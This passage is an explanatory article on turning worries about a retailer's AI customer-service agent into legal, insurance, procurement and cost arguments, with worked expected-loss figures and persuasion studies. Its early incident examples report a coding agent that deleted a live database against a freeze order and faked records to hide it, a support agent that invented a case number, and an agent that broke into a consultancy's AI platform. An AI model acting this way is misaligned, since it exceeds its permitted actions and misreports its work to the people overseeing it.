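# Putting AI safety concerns in terms of liability, insurance, procurement and cost

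## What does it mean to put a safety concern in a buyer's terms?

A safety concern is a worry that a technology will hurt somebody. Putting it in a buyer's terms means forecasting what damages, lost work, uninsured losses or extra staff may cost an organisation if it buys the product as it stands. The result is a business case, which is an argument that an action will benefit the organisation financially. People who make this case for artificial intelligence (AI) safety hope that self-interest will achieve what appeals to responsibility did not. In the opinion piece *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) writes that research institutes have long urged companies to adopt testing, outside validation and risk assessments, with "only marginal success", and that insurers who back away from AI may supply the missing incentive. Riedenstein does not measure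 the effect of either the institutes' appeals or the insurers' withdrawal.

### An AI agent for a retailer

Suppose a retailer is considering an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as write text, to answer customers on its busy website. The agent would explain delivery and returns, look up orders and issue refunds. The company that builds the agent is the developer, and the retailer that would buy and use it is the deployer. One of the retailer's engineers has tried the agent and fears that it will state policies the retailer does not have, leak customers' data, or take unauthorised actions, such as refunding the wrong order.

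Similar things have happened elsewhere. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare within 90 days after his flight, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for the error, as *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal article, recounts. The trade site CX Foundation (2026) describes a support agent that gave a customer a case number, then admitted that the number was fake and that no ticket existed. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, list worse cases. A coding agent made by the company Replit, under instructions to freeze all changes, deleted a live database and faked about 4,000 records to cover the loss. Another agent broke into an internal AI platform at the consultancy McKinsey and within two hours could read and rewrite its database. (Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, which gives him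 a reason to dwell on such losses.)

The engineer's ethical objection is that the retailer would be treating its customers badly. They cannot inspect the agent, they have good reason to trust what a shop tells them, and some of them would lose money or privacy so that the retailer could save on wages. That is wrong even if no customer ever finds out. But the engineer may have no obvious person to raise this objection with in a company where each manager answers for a budget, a contract or a set of targets. So the engineer might instead make four business claims, each to a different colleague.

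She would tell the company's lawyers that it could be sued. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the CMA, Britain's competition and consumer regulator, says a business is as responsible for what its AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Breaches of consumer law can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and possibly an order to compensate customers. The lawyers might still not be worried, because a large retailer can afford a few rulings like the one against Air Canada. That airline's error cost it 812 Canadian dollars, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Her better argument is that one agent may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks.

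The head of operations would hear a claim about reliability, namely that the system will fail too often. If it invents a case number, the customer calls again, angrier, and an employee has to sort out both the original problem and the false number. This manager will want to know how many conversations go wrong, but a simple count gives a misspelt street name the same weight as a disclosed home address, so the rare, serious failures that worry the engineer can go unnoticed.

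The warning "Our policy will not pay" is meant for the risk manager, who buys the company's insurance. CSIS argues that for many, perhaps most, businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. Its main example is from oil shipping, where in 2012 the United States and its European allies kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude by cutting off their liability insurance. Without that insurance, a ship could dock at almost no major oil terminal. The argument is weaker for a retailer's chatbot, because a retailer generally does not need proof of insurance to switch one on unless a lender or trading partner demands it. The risk manager may simply accept the gap in coverage.

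The finance department would hear that supervision and repair will cost more than the agent saves. To check this, it would look at the total cost of ownership, which is everything a purchase costs over its life, including supervision, errors, repairs, claims and replacement. The CMA tells businesses to keep a human in the loop who actively checks that the agent is making correct decisions, and to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review its exchanges about refunds. The business pays those people whether or not anything goes wrong, so this claim, unlike the one about lawsuits, can be true even if there is never an accident. Whether it is true for a given retailer depends on figures that the retailer has to estimate.

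All four claims can be false while the ethical objection still holds. Suppose the agent wrongly tells a customer that she has lost her right to return a faulty kettle, and she believes it and gives up. There is no lawsuit or insurance claim, the conversation is recorded as resolved, and the retailer keeps her money. Economists call her loss an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, so that neither buyer nor seller counts it. The transaction here is the sale of the agent, and the customer took no part in it.

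### How a large organisation buys

It matters when the engineer speaks, as well as to whom. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators issued in 2023, sets out in detail how a bank should buy from outside suppliers. It does not apply to retailers, and it may be replaced. A client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), reports that regulators proposed a new text in September 2026 that drops the lists of factors to consider in areas such as contract negotiation. The public can comment until December 16, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), and the 2023 version stands until the regulators finish. The 2023 guidance remains useful because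 it describes steps that other large companies probably take less formally.

A purchase begins with a requirement, a statement of what the organisation needs. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, a bank at this stage weighs the arrangement's benefits and risks, its direct and indirect costs, the potential harm to consumers, and the bank's ability to supervise the supplier. The retailer spends the least if it decides at this stage that the agent may explain the refund policy but may not issue refunds.

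Next the buyer investigates possible suppliers, usually with a long questionnaire. The topics in the guidance include the supplier's finances, pending litigation, security testing, incident reporting, subcontractors and insurance. If a supplier declines to answer, the bank should record the gap and look for other evidence, add safeguards of its own, or consider a different supplier. Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying*, which draws on a survey of nearly 18,000 business buyers, found that more than 60% paid for a trial, and that just over a third planned to go on to the full version with the same provider. For the retailer, a few weeks' trial would probably expose an agent that often misstates the returns policy, but it could easily miss a data leak that happens once a year.

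The buyer can then use the contract to turn a worry into an obligation. A service-level agreement sets the performance the supplier must deliver. An audit right lets the buyer, or an independent examiner, check the supplier's work. In an indemnity, one party promises to pay another party's losses of a stated kind, while a liability cap limits what one party can make the other pay. The guidance advises banks to ask whether any cap is in proportion to the loss they might suffer. It also warns against performance measures that reward volume or speed without regard for accuracy or harm to customers. A retailer that paid its supplier for every conversation closed would be making that mistake, because the conversation with the customer who had the faulty kettle would count as a success.

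After signing the contract, the buyer monitors the supplier until renewal. The guidance suggests periodic reviews and, if new risks appear, renegotiation. But by then the retailer may have moved or dismissed the staff who used to answer customers, and the engineer who raises a concern is asking the retailer to undo a decision.

In Forrester's survey, an average of 14 people took part in purchases with generative AI features, compared with seven in purchases without them. Procurement staff, the specialists who run purchases, were decision-makers in 53% of buying cycles. In the *2026 buyer behavior report* (2026) from G2, a company that sells services to software vendors, respondents most often named the IT security review as the cause of delay between choosing a vendor and completing the purchase (39%), ahead of budget approval (32%). The engineer can therefore raise her fear of leaked data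 in the security review. There may be no reviewer responsible for her fear that the agent will mislead customers, so she may have to find one.

### How insurance works

An insurance policyholder pays a known price, the premium, for cover against an uncertain loss. The deductible is the part of each covered loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything, and the limit is the most that the insurer will pay. If a firm's fire policy has a deductible of $10,000 and a limit of $1 million, a fire that does $200,000 of damage costs the firm $10,000 and the insurer $190,000. If the damage is $3 million, the insurer pays at most $1 million and the firm pays the rest. An exclusion is wording that removes a kind of loss from cover. Some American insurers are now preparing exclusions for AI.

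Before selling a policy, an insurer assesses the applicant to decide whether to offer cover, at what price and on what conditions. This assessment, called underwriting, is where insurance can affect safety. An insurer might charge the retailer less if an employee approves every refund above a certain size, or refuse cover if no one does. Insurers call such a measure a control, meaning something that lowers the chance or the size of a loss.

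One problem with insurance is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else pays for the loss. A retailer newly insured against its AI agent's mistakes might let the agent approve large refunds that an employee used to check. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, identifies the danger that insured users will use agents for higher-stakes tasks. A deductible helps because the policyholder still pays part of every loss.

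Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest applicants to be the most eager to buy insurance. If an insurer charges every retailer the same premium, a retailer whose AI agent issues refunds unsupervised gets a bargain, while one whose agent only gives opening hours overpays and drops out. The remaining customers are riskier on average, so the premium has to rise, which drives out the next most careful firm. An insurer that could tell the two retailers apart would charge them different premiums. But according to CSIS, insurers cannot see which AI models their customers run, for what purposes, or whether the controls they describe exist. Until insurers can see this, a careful retailer is unlikely to get a discount.

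### Three tests of success

If the engineer makes her four claims and later says they worked, she could mean that the buyer listened, e.g. the lawyers read her memo or procurement added a question about false statements to the questionnaire. Persuasion experiments can measure this fairly easily. She could also mean that the buyer paid for a change, e.g. by hiring reviewers, choosing a more expensive product or launching later. Or she could mean that harm fell, so that fewer customers were misled, were exposed or lost money than if she had said nothing.

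A buyer can respond to a safety concern by spending money without reducing harm. The retailer might respond to the liability claim by paying lawyers to rewrite its terms and conditions. According to Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026), the American chain changed its terms in March 2026 so that any order placed by its new AI shopping assistant counts as authorised by the customer, even if the assistant makes a mistake. Whatever else Target did to make the assistant accurate, the new clause only determines who pays for a wrong order and doesn't prevent one. Buying liability insurance has a similar weakness, although it makes an injured customer more likely to receive compensation.

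Harm also has to be measured separately from policies sold or contracts signed. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers and doctors in American anaesthesia pooled malpractice claims to find out what was going wrong, and doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid premiums 15–25% lower. Deaths, which are the right measure here, fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though it is harder to establish how much of that fall the insurers caused.

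Even a count of AI failures is ambiguous, because the total can rise while the rate falls. Trout and colleagues built one index of AI incidents, from press reports, lawsuits and developers' disclosures, and another of AI use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents rose nearly fourfold and use about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80%. The researchers consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Taken at face value, the figures would please a head of operations, who cares about the failure rate, even though the public experienced almost four times as many incidents. Similarly, if the retailer's agent has half the error rate of its former staff but answers ten times as many questions, five times as many customers will get a wrong answer.

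## How is a safety concern turned into a cost?

The engineer who fears that the retailer's AI agent will mislead customers or leak their data has not yet given her colleagues any figures. To do so, she would estimate what the agent's failures will cost in an average year, then check whether a safeguard would reduce that cost by more than its own price. Insurers and computer security specialists have worked this way for decades. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025), a paper that classifies threats to AI systems, recommends the same approach because it lets organisations "assign a monetary value to model error rates". The arithmetic is easy, but good numbers are hard to find. The retailer's numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

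### Naming the loss

To price a concern such as "the agent is unreliable", the engineer has to replace it with loss events, meaning things that could happen on a particular day and cost somebody money. For example, the agent might tell a customer something false about an order, which an employee then has to put right, or it might disclose the order histories of 400,000 customers. She should define the events so that they don't overlap, because a wrong refund listed under both "errors" and "fraud" will be counted twice.

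The description also needs to include the setting. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* argues against putting a single price on the risk of an AI product, because the loss depends on what the agent did and where. A command that deletes a database does little damage on a test system but a great deal on a live one. A false statement about returns costs more if the customer bought a sofa than if she bought a kettle.

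Some losses, such as an injury or a death, are awkward to price because somebody has to choose a dollar value for them. Ford's 1970s memo became notorious for putting a dollar value on deaths in fuel fires.

### Frequency and size

Suppose the agent handles one million conversations a year and gets 0.5% of them materially wrong, and that each of those 5,000 mistakes costs $40 to put right. The ordinary errors then cost $200,000 a year. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance each year of the large leak, which would cost $10 million, or $25 for each of the 400,000 customers. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives another $200,000. The sum is the expected annual loss, which is the probability of each kind of loss in a year times its size, added up:

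(5,000 × $40) + (0.02 × $10,000,000) = $400,000

The retailer will usually lose about $200,000 in a year, and once in a long while about $10.2 million. The expected loss of $400,000 is an average over many imaginary years, so it is useful for comparing options but is a poor forecast for any single year.

Each input should be a range. If the retailer checks 2,000 conversations during a trial and finds ten bad ones, its best estimate of the error rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24% to 0.92%, which would put the yearly cost of ordinary errors between $96,000 and $368,000. The $40 figure is also uncertain, and might be as low as $25 or as high as $70. To combine the two ranges, analysts usually have a computer draw thousands of random combinations and report the range that contains, say, 90% of the results. Multiplying the two lowest figures and then the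 two highest would give $60,000 to $644,000, which is too wide because both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together.

A trial can't do the same for the leak. The retailer would have to run an unchanged agent for about 150 years without a leak to show, with 95% confidence, that the yearly chance was below 2%. One year without a leak at 150 similar retailers would be equally strong evidence if their risks were independent, which is why people in the field want shared data on incidents.

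### Showing the tail separately

A tail loss is a rare loss that is far larger than ordinary ones. Averaging it with other losses hides how large it could be. Suppose the retailer's security team objects that a leak might not cost exactly $10 million, and proposes a 1% yearly chance of a $2 million leak, a 0.8% chance of a $10 million leak and a 0.2% chance of a $50 million leak. The total chance is still 2% and the expected cost is still $200,000, but half of that cost now comes from the $50 million leak, which has a one in 500 chance of happening each year.

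| Amount | Chance that the year's losses exceed it, if every leak costs $10 million | Chance that they exceed it, if leaks vary in size |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| $1 million | 2% | 2% |
| $5 million | 2% | 1% |
| $20 million | 0% | 0.2% |

A loss-exceedance curve plots such figures, with the amounts on the horizontal axis and the chances on the vertical axis. A risk manager can pick the amount that would bankrupt the company, perhaps $30 million, and read off the chance of losing more than that. She can also see how much insurance would leave unpaid. If its policy had a $10 million limit, the retailer would have to pay $40 million itself after the worst leak.

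Ordinary errors can turn into tail losses if they share a cause. If each conversation goes wrong independently, at a known rate of 0.5%, there will nearly always be between about 4,860 and 5,140 mistakes, and the yearly cost will vary by less than $6,000 either way. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) rates hallucination, the tendency of AI models to state falsehoods confidently, as one of the more insurable AI risks, partly because such losses are often independent between deployments and because contracts or claim limits bound their size. Within a single deployment, though, independence is doubtful. If the retailer loads an outdated returns policy into the agent and 60,000 customers hear the wrong deadline before anyone notices, correcting the error at $40 each would cost $2.4 million. Independence between deployments is also doubtful, because three companies supply the underlying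 models for over 80% of them, according to Trout and colleagues.

### Pricing the control

The engineer proposes that employees check the 50,000 conversations a year in which the agent is about to pay a refund or reveal personal data. Each check takes four minutes, and a reviewer costs $36 an hour including overheads, so a check costs $2.40 and the control costs $120,000 a year. A fuller estimate would include the software that holds the conversations and the business lost when customers get tired of waiting. Suppose the reviewers halve both kinds of loss.

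| Yearly cost | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Large leak (expected) | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Reviewers | $0 | $120,000 |
| Total | $400,000 | $320,000 |

The reviewers save $200,000 and cost $120,000, for a net gain of $80,000 a year. The retailer would have trouble seeing this gain in its accounts. In a year that would have had no leak even without them, the reviewers save only $100,000, which is $20,000 less than they cost. After five such years, a new head of operations could point to $100,000 of apparent waste and dismiss the reviewers. Even without reviewers, a company has about an 82% chance of going ten years without a leak, so most companies' experience would seem to support that decision.

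The claim that review halves both losses also needs evidence. Reviewers might catch half of the wrong refunds but none of the leaks, if the leaks happen through a part of the system they never see. Review would then cost $20,000 a year more than it saves. To break even, it has to remove at least a tenth of the expected loss from leaks as well as half of the wrong refunds.

A finance department would include these sums in the total cost of ownership. Suppose that the retailer's staff can answer the million conversations for $3 million a year, and that running the agent costs $1.2 million, including the employees who take over when it gets stuck. Adding the expected losses brings the agent's cost to $1.6 million without reviewers and $1.52 million with them. The engineer can make a good case for adding reviewers, but has almost no case for keeping the old system. The agent's error rate would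 have to reach 4%, eight times the estimate, before the unreviewed agent cost as much as the staff. The $3 million for staff also leaves out the cost of correcting their mistakes.

### When someone else bears the loss

The example so far assumes that the retailer bears all the losses. Suppose instead that it pays only a tenth of the cost of a leak, or $1 million, because most of the harm is fraud against its customers, few of whom could trace the fraud to the leak. The retailer's own expected loss falls to $220,000, with $200,000 from ordinary errors and $20,000 from the leak. The reviewers would then save the retailer $110,000, which is less than the $120,000 they cost.

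The reviewers prevent as much harm as before, but hiring them would now leave the retailer $10,000 worse off. If the customers' losses are counted, the reviewers are still worth $80,000 more than they cost. With these figures, the retailer recovers the cost of the reviewers only if it bears at least a fifth of the cost of a leak.

Some reputational damage is probably real, but if the engineer picks a large sum for it just to close the gap, a competent finance department will notice and may then distrust the rest of her figures.

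### How much is worth spending

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, considered a company that can spend any amount on protecting information. They showed that, under certain assumptions, the best amount is never more than about 37% (1/e) of the expected loss.

Their company cares only about its average costs. Spending lowers the probability of a breach but not the damage one would do, and each additional dollar achieves less than the one before. Gordon and Loeb proved the bound for two families of curves relating spending to probability. In the simpler family, each extra dollar removes the same proportion of whatever expected loss remains. If X is the expected loss with no spending and k is the strength of the safeguards, spending z dollars leaves an expected loss of X·e^(−kz), and the company wants to minimise

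z + X·e^(−kz)

The company should keep spending until the last dollar saves one dollar, which happens when kX·e^(−kz) = 1. Solving for the amount spent, z, gives ln(kX)/k. As a share of the original expected loss, X, this spending is ln(u)/u, where u = kX is the amount saved by the first dollar spent. The share reaches its maximum of 1/e when u = e.

If the first dollar spent on safeguards saves less than a dollar, the company should spend nothing. If it saves $2.72, the company should spend 37% of the expected loss. The share falls to 23% if the first dollar saves $10, and to under 5% if it saves $100, because a small amount of spending on such effective safeguards removes most of the risk. The share never exceeds 37%, so a company that always spends that much will usually overspend.

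The algebra isn't specific to security, so the retailer could apply it to its agent if the assumptions fit. On an expected loss of $400,000, its ceiling on spending would be about $147,000, and the reviewers would cost less than that. If the retailer bears only a tenth of the cost of a leak, the ceiling drops to about $81,000.

The bound fails when protection is all or nothing. Suppose the only effective safeguard is a $300,000 system that prevents the entire expected loss of $400,000, and half of it would achieve nothing. Buying the system costs 75% of the expected loss and still leaves the retailer $100,000 better off. The bound also fails for a company that a single large loss could ruin, which may sensibly pay more than its average loss to avoid the risk, as anyone who buys insurance does. The bound doesn't limit what a government might reasonably require, since the company in Gordon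 and Loeb's model counts only its own losses.

### What one uncertain input does

The 2% chance of a leak has the least evidence behind it of any number in the retailer's calculation. The next table changes only that number.

| Yearly chance of a $10 million leak | Net gain from reviewers if the retailer bears all of the loss | Net gain if it bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | −$10,000 | −$19,000 |
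| 0.4% | $0 | −$18,000 |
| 2% | $80,000 | −$10,000 |
| 5% | $230,000 | $5,000 |

People can choose 5% or 0.2% as the yearly chance of a leak, depending on whether they want the reviewers, without making an arithmetical error. Presenting the break-even point is therefore more honest, and probably more persuasive. Savings on ordinary errors cover all but $20,000 of the reviewers' cost, and halving the chance of a $10 million leak saves $5 million times that chance. If the retailer bears the whole loss, the reviewers are worth their cost when the yearly chance is above 0.4%, or one in 250. The head of security may be sure that the chance is higher than that without knowing whether it is 1% or 3%. If the retailer bears only a tenth of the loss, the break-even chance rises to 4%, or one in 25, and the head of security can no longer be sure that the true chance is higher.

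She can use the same test to see which inputs deserve more research. If the chance of a leak is 2% and the retailer bears the full loss, the reviewers are worth their cost as long as the error rate is above 0.1%. The trial estimated the rate at between 0.24% and 0.92%, so a longer trial that measured it more precisely would not change the decision. Her time would be better spent finding out how leaks happen and who would pay for them.

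### What the loss records contain

Ideally she would look up how many companies run similar agents, how many of them had a leak last year, and what each leak cost, but these figures are not available anywhere. The closest source is *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2026 study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research institute RAND. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that they examined 249 lawsuits and 713 public incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Misinformation or deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) were involved in 599 of the incidents (84%), and 150 of the lawsuits (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

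That leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits for everything else, including any that resemble the retailer's case. Sellers (2026) writes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that deployers "barely register in the data yet". Deployers may rarely suffer losses, or they may rarely disclose them. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy* gives some reason to suspect the second. It attributed 61% of 133 incidents from 2025 to misuse and 27% to unreliable outputs. It found few cases of bias or of drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, and suggests that companies often don't disclose such internal failures.

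The engineer also cannot multiply a count of incidents by the cost of an average lawsuit, because the two describe different events. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared recorded AI incidents with the opinions of American federal courts. Intellectual property accounted for 28.79% of the opinions, while the closest incident category accounted for 0.20% of incidents. Failures and limitations of AI systems, the category that covers most of her worries, made up 26.42% of incidents and had no clear counterpart among the opinions.

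*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports that the Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical survey, counted 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It considers these severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reports only of grave cases. But AI use has grown much faster than the counts, as Trout and colleagues' indexes showed, so the counts can't be used as frequencies. The AI Incident Database (2026), the public collection from which RAND drew its incidents, warns readers not to treat the themes in its roundups as measures of how often particular harms occur. One group of reports in its summer 2026 roundup came partly from a deliberate search for local cases.

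Growth figures for lawsuits need similar care. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that American lawsuits over generative AI grew 978% from 2021 to 2025. CSIS attributes the same percentage to Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance, and describes it as growth in cumulative lawsuits. A cumulative total can never fall, and this one was almost zero in 2021. The percentage also doesn't measure a retailer's chance of being sued.

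### How large the losses are

Recorded losses range from the few hundred dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to the $1.5 billion that the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay authors over pirated books. S&P Global describes a 2024 fraud in which an employee of a Hong Kong firm transferred about $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the firm's finance chief. The largest loss is more than a million times the smallest, so an average would be of little use to a retailer. Anthropic's settlement, for example, arose from how it obtained training data, and the retailer does not obtain training data.

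Reuters (2025) reports another figure from Testudo, a median of $4 million in damages for settled AI lawsuits. Using $4 million as the cost of a lawsuit in the retailer's calculation would be a mistake. The figure excludes complaints that never became lawsuits and, presumably, settlements with secret terms. It is also a median, and calculating an expected loss requires a mean. If three cases settled for $1 million, $4 million and $1.5 billion, the median would be $4 million and the mean about $502 million.

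Companies that sell security products often publish surveys giving the average "cost of a breach", and these have related problems. A survey of companies that suffered a breach can't show how likely a breach is. Much of the reported cost may be respondents' guesses about lost customers. Some surveys divide the total by the number of exposed records to get a price per record. Legal and investigation costs don't grow in proportion to the records, so that price can be badly wrong for a breach of a different size. The $25 per customer in the retailer's case has the same weakness.

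Brokers' surveys are a little closer to what the engineer needs. One in five insurance professionals surveyed by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year, according to the article *Gallagher Re* on the trade site Captive.com. To turn this into a probability, she would need to know how many clients each professional has. If each has 20, and those who reported a loss had only one affected client, the yearly rate is 1% per client; if each has 200, it is 0.1%. The retailer's break-even point of 0.4% lies between the two.

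### Estimating without a history

Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) notes that insurers also lack reliable data on AI incidents with which to predict risk. CSIS wants the American government to build a database that would show how often incidents happen and how large they are. This would help most with common, stable kinds of failure, but past losses may be a poor guide to the risks of newer agents. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, and they expect risk models built on past claims to lag behind.

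One proposal is for insurers to use scores from performance tests in place of some of the missing history. The retailer could do this on a small scale. If its testers succeed in ten of 10,000 attempts to make the agent reveal another customer's order, and it expects 2,000 such attempts a year from real fraudsters, it should plan for about two disclosures a year. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the testers resemble the fraudsters, who may be more inventive and will share any trick that works. The estimate also covers only single orders and doesn't give the probability of a leak of 400,000.

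*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes a way to price AI events that have never happened. The American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter would have it run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise estimates losses from a written scenario, so the result depends heavily on which consequences the scenario includes. Trout and colleagues estimate that one AI catastrophe would cause about $100 billion in direct damage, but that the economy would lose several trillion dollars if the catastrophe set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover.

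The retailer's engineer can write her own scenario. She would trace which records the agent can reach, how long a leak could continue before someone noticed, and what the retailer would then owe customers, regulators and lawyers. This might well show that $10 million is too low, or that the agent never needed access to most of the records. It would not give her the probability of the leak, so she would still have to ask her colleagues whether they think it is greater than one in 250.

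## Do money arguments persuade managers better than moral ones?

The retailer's engineer now has a figure to show her colleagues and has to decide whether to lead with it. Management researchers would call her effort issue selling, which means trying to get managers to spend time, money or attention on an issue they did not choose themselves. According to earlier research, employees tend to think economic language works best for this. Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) set out to challenge that research in *The money or the morals?*. Their study and the others most relevant to her choice mainly concern social causes such as the environment, so they are only indirect evidence about how to raise concerns over an AI agent that might leak data.

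### Moral arguments that fit the company

Mayer and colleagues carried out three field surveys and one experiment. In one survey, 141 working adults recalled raising a social issue, such as disaster relief or racial inequality at work, with a superior and described how they had argued for it. According to the University of Michigan's *Fostering social change at work takes more than money* (2019), they had most success when they used a moral argument and also said the issue fit the organisation's mission and values.

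People may misremember why they succeeded, so another survey questioned 88 pairs of employees and managers. Each employee reported how much they had appealed to values, made a business case and linked the issue to the company's mission. The manager rated how persuasive the employee had been and reported whether the organisation had acted. Managers again gave more time and money to an issue when the employee combined moral language with the mission. Economic language was less effective, as was moral language alone. Mayer thinks a moral appeal with no link to the company's values can backfire because it draws attention to how little the issue has to do with the company's work.

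Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause* points out that managers at a water utility are easier to win over for a clean-water campaign than managers at a paper mill. But the utility's managers might have supported the campaign however their employees described it. Because the employees in the surveys chose both their causes and their arguments, we can't tell whether well-chosen words persuaded managers or some issues were just easier to sell. The difference matters to an engineer with an AI safety concern, because she can change only how she describes it.

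Her issue probably does fit. If the retailer tells customers that they can rely on its advice, she can point out that the agent will give materially wrong answers to about 5,000 of them a year. Mayer and colleagues found that moral language worked by making managers expect to feel guilty, and did not find that it worked by making them want to do good. This suggests reminding managers of a promise the company has already made.

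### Why the experiment favoured money

In the experiment, 170 adults imagined that they were supervisors at a manufacturing company and that an employee had suggested a green technology. They read economic and moral arguments for it and rated how persuasive the employee was. This time the economic argument did better.

The paper's abstract still presents the experiment as support for moral language that fits the organisation's values. Both results can be true if linking the moral argument to those values improved it but left it weaker than the economic one. The more important result for the engineer is that the economic argument worked better than the moral one.

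Mayer suggests that participants may have focused on the bottom line because they thought managers should. It is also hard to feel guilty about letting down an imaginary employee, so the experiment may have removed the guilt that made moral arguments work in the surveys. Finally, new factory equipment may have sounded to participants more like an ordinary investment than a good cause.

The surveys better capture how real managers respond to people they know, so they are closer to the situation of an engineer talking to her own manager. The experiment better isolates the effect of the argument, and it may be the better guide if she is sending a memo to someone in procurement she has never met.

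### Believing the business case without acting on it

People may recommend an argument that does little to persuade them personally. Rode, Heinz and colleagues (2021), in *How to encourage business professionals to adopt sustainable practices?*, tested the effect of both kinds of argument on 210 employed or self-employed people from 19 countries, 71% of them from the United Kingdom. Slightly more than half were managers with authority over staff, budgets or purchasing. The researchers describe the design in *Encouraging Sustainability*, a general-audience article in INSEAD Knowledge. One group saw videos and arguments saying that sustainability pays, another saw material saying that it is a company's responsibility, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then answered questions about their own motivation and said how inclined they were to approve various environmental investments by a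 hypothetical company.

The responsibility group thought it harder to get businesses involved in sustainability than the other two groups did. Rode and colleagues take this to mean that professionals expect the business case to work better. But people who saw the business case reported no stronger motivation or intention to act. They were also no more likely than the responsibility group to approve investments that would bring profit or a better reputation. When an investment would lose money and do nothing for the company's reputation, their approval fell much further than in either other group. The difference from the control group suggests that the business case put people off such investments.

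The engineer may have to propose this kind of investment. If the retailer bears only a tenth of the cost of a leak, her reviewers would cost the company $10,000 a year more than they save it. She would have taught her colleagues to ask whether a safeguard pays for itself, and would then have to tell them that this one doesn't. The experiment is fairly weak evidence that they would then refuse, because it had only about 70 people in each group and none of them were spending real money.

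Sebastian Hafenbrädl and Daniel Waeger suggest that the business case may also fail to motivate executives because they already believe it. In their four studies of executives and students, summarised in IESE Insight's *Social responsibility*, people who thought the market economy fair also tended to think that social responsibility pays, but they were no more likely to take meaningful action. The researchers attribute this to weaker moral emotions, such as guilt and outrage, which implies that more evidence of profit would not help. But the belief that responsibility pays is much vaguer than the claim that reviewers would save the retailer $80,000 a year, which the finance director presumably does not believe until he sees the figures.

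There is some evidence from behaviour as well as questionnaires. Christopher Luederitz and Animesh Animesh of McGill University ran Facebook advertisements that invited small and medium-sized businesses to a website about sustainability. Some advertisements used a story about money, others a story about helping people or about achievement. Those about helping people or achievement drew 55% more clicks than those about money, according to Delve's *Convince small businesses to go green by appealing to their better nature*. But a click costs nothing, and the owner of a small firm is freer to follow her conscience than a manager who has to defend a budget.

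In their review, *The business case for sustainability*, Schifeling and Etzion (2024) argue that a business case is neither sufficient nor necessary for organisations to act on sustainability. As evidence that it is insufficient, they cite a 2009 report in which McKinsey identified $1.2 trillion of profitable energy-saving measures that nobody had carried out. It is often unnecessary because most organisations have several goals, and groups inside them push for projects they favour whether or not these are profitable.

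They also describe two ways that relying on a business case can hurt the person making it, and the engineer is vulnerable to both. Opponents can demand a number that nobody can supply, such as the yearly chance of a large leak. And if sales fall, a project that made financial sense when she proposed it may no longer do so, and the logical decision would then be to drop it.

Schifeling and Etzion go too far when they write that research shows the business case to be "simply ineffective" at motivating action. They cite a paper by Mayer and colleagues in which money arguments did better in an experiment. Schifeling and Etzion also acknowledge that the business case can win small reforms that make larger ones easier, and that people who use it may have judged their organisations correctly.

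### Dollars or trees

A manager's decision can also depend on the unit used in the question. In *A Dollar for a Tree or a Tree for a Dollar?*, Church, Jiang and colleagues (2019) had 70 students play division managers in a company whose board had endorsed a tree-planting project. Each could spend up to $1,000 of the division's money on it. The researchers asked some students how many dollars they wanted to spend and the others how many trees they wanted to plant. All the students knew that a tree cost $1 on average, so the questions were financially identical.

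The researchers donated 1% of whatever a student spent on trees to a real tree-planting charity and paid the student 1% of whatever was left. A student who planted nothing therefore took home $10 more than one who planted 1,000 trees. Two weeks earlier, the students had said how strongly they believed companies should sacrifice profit for social causes. The researchers left out those who answered at the midpoint of the scale.

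They later ran a similar study with 76 people on an executive programme at a Chinese university. These participants chose between $100,000 and $300,000, or the same number of trees, and had no money of their own at stake.

| Average investment | Question in dollars | Question in trees |
|---|---|---|
| Students who favoured sacrificing profit | $545 | $713 |
| Students who did not | $501 | $474 |
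| Executives who favoured sacrificing profit | $134,615 | $204,545 |
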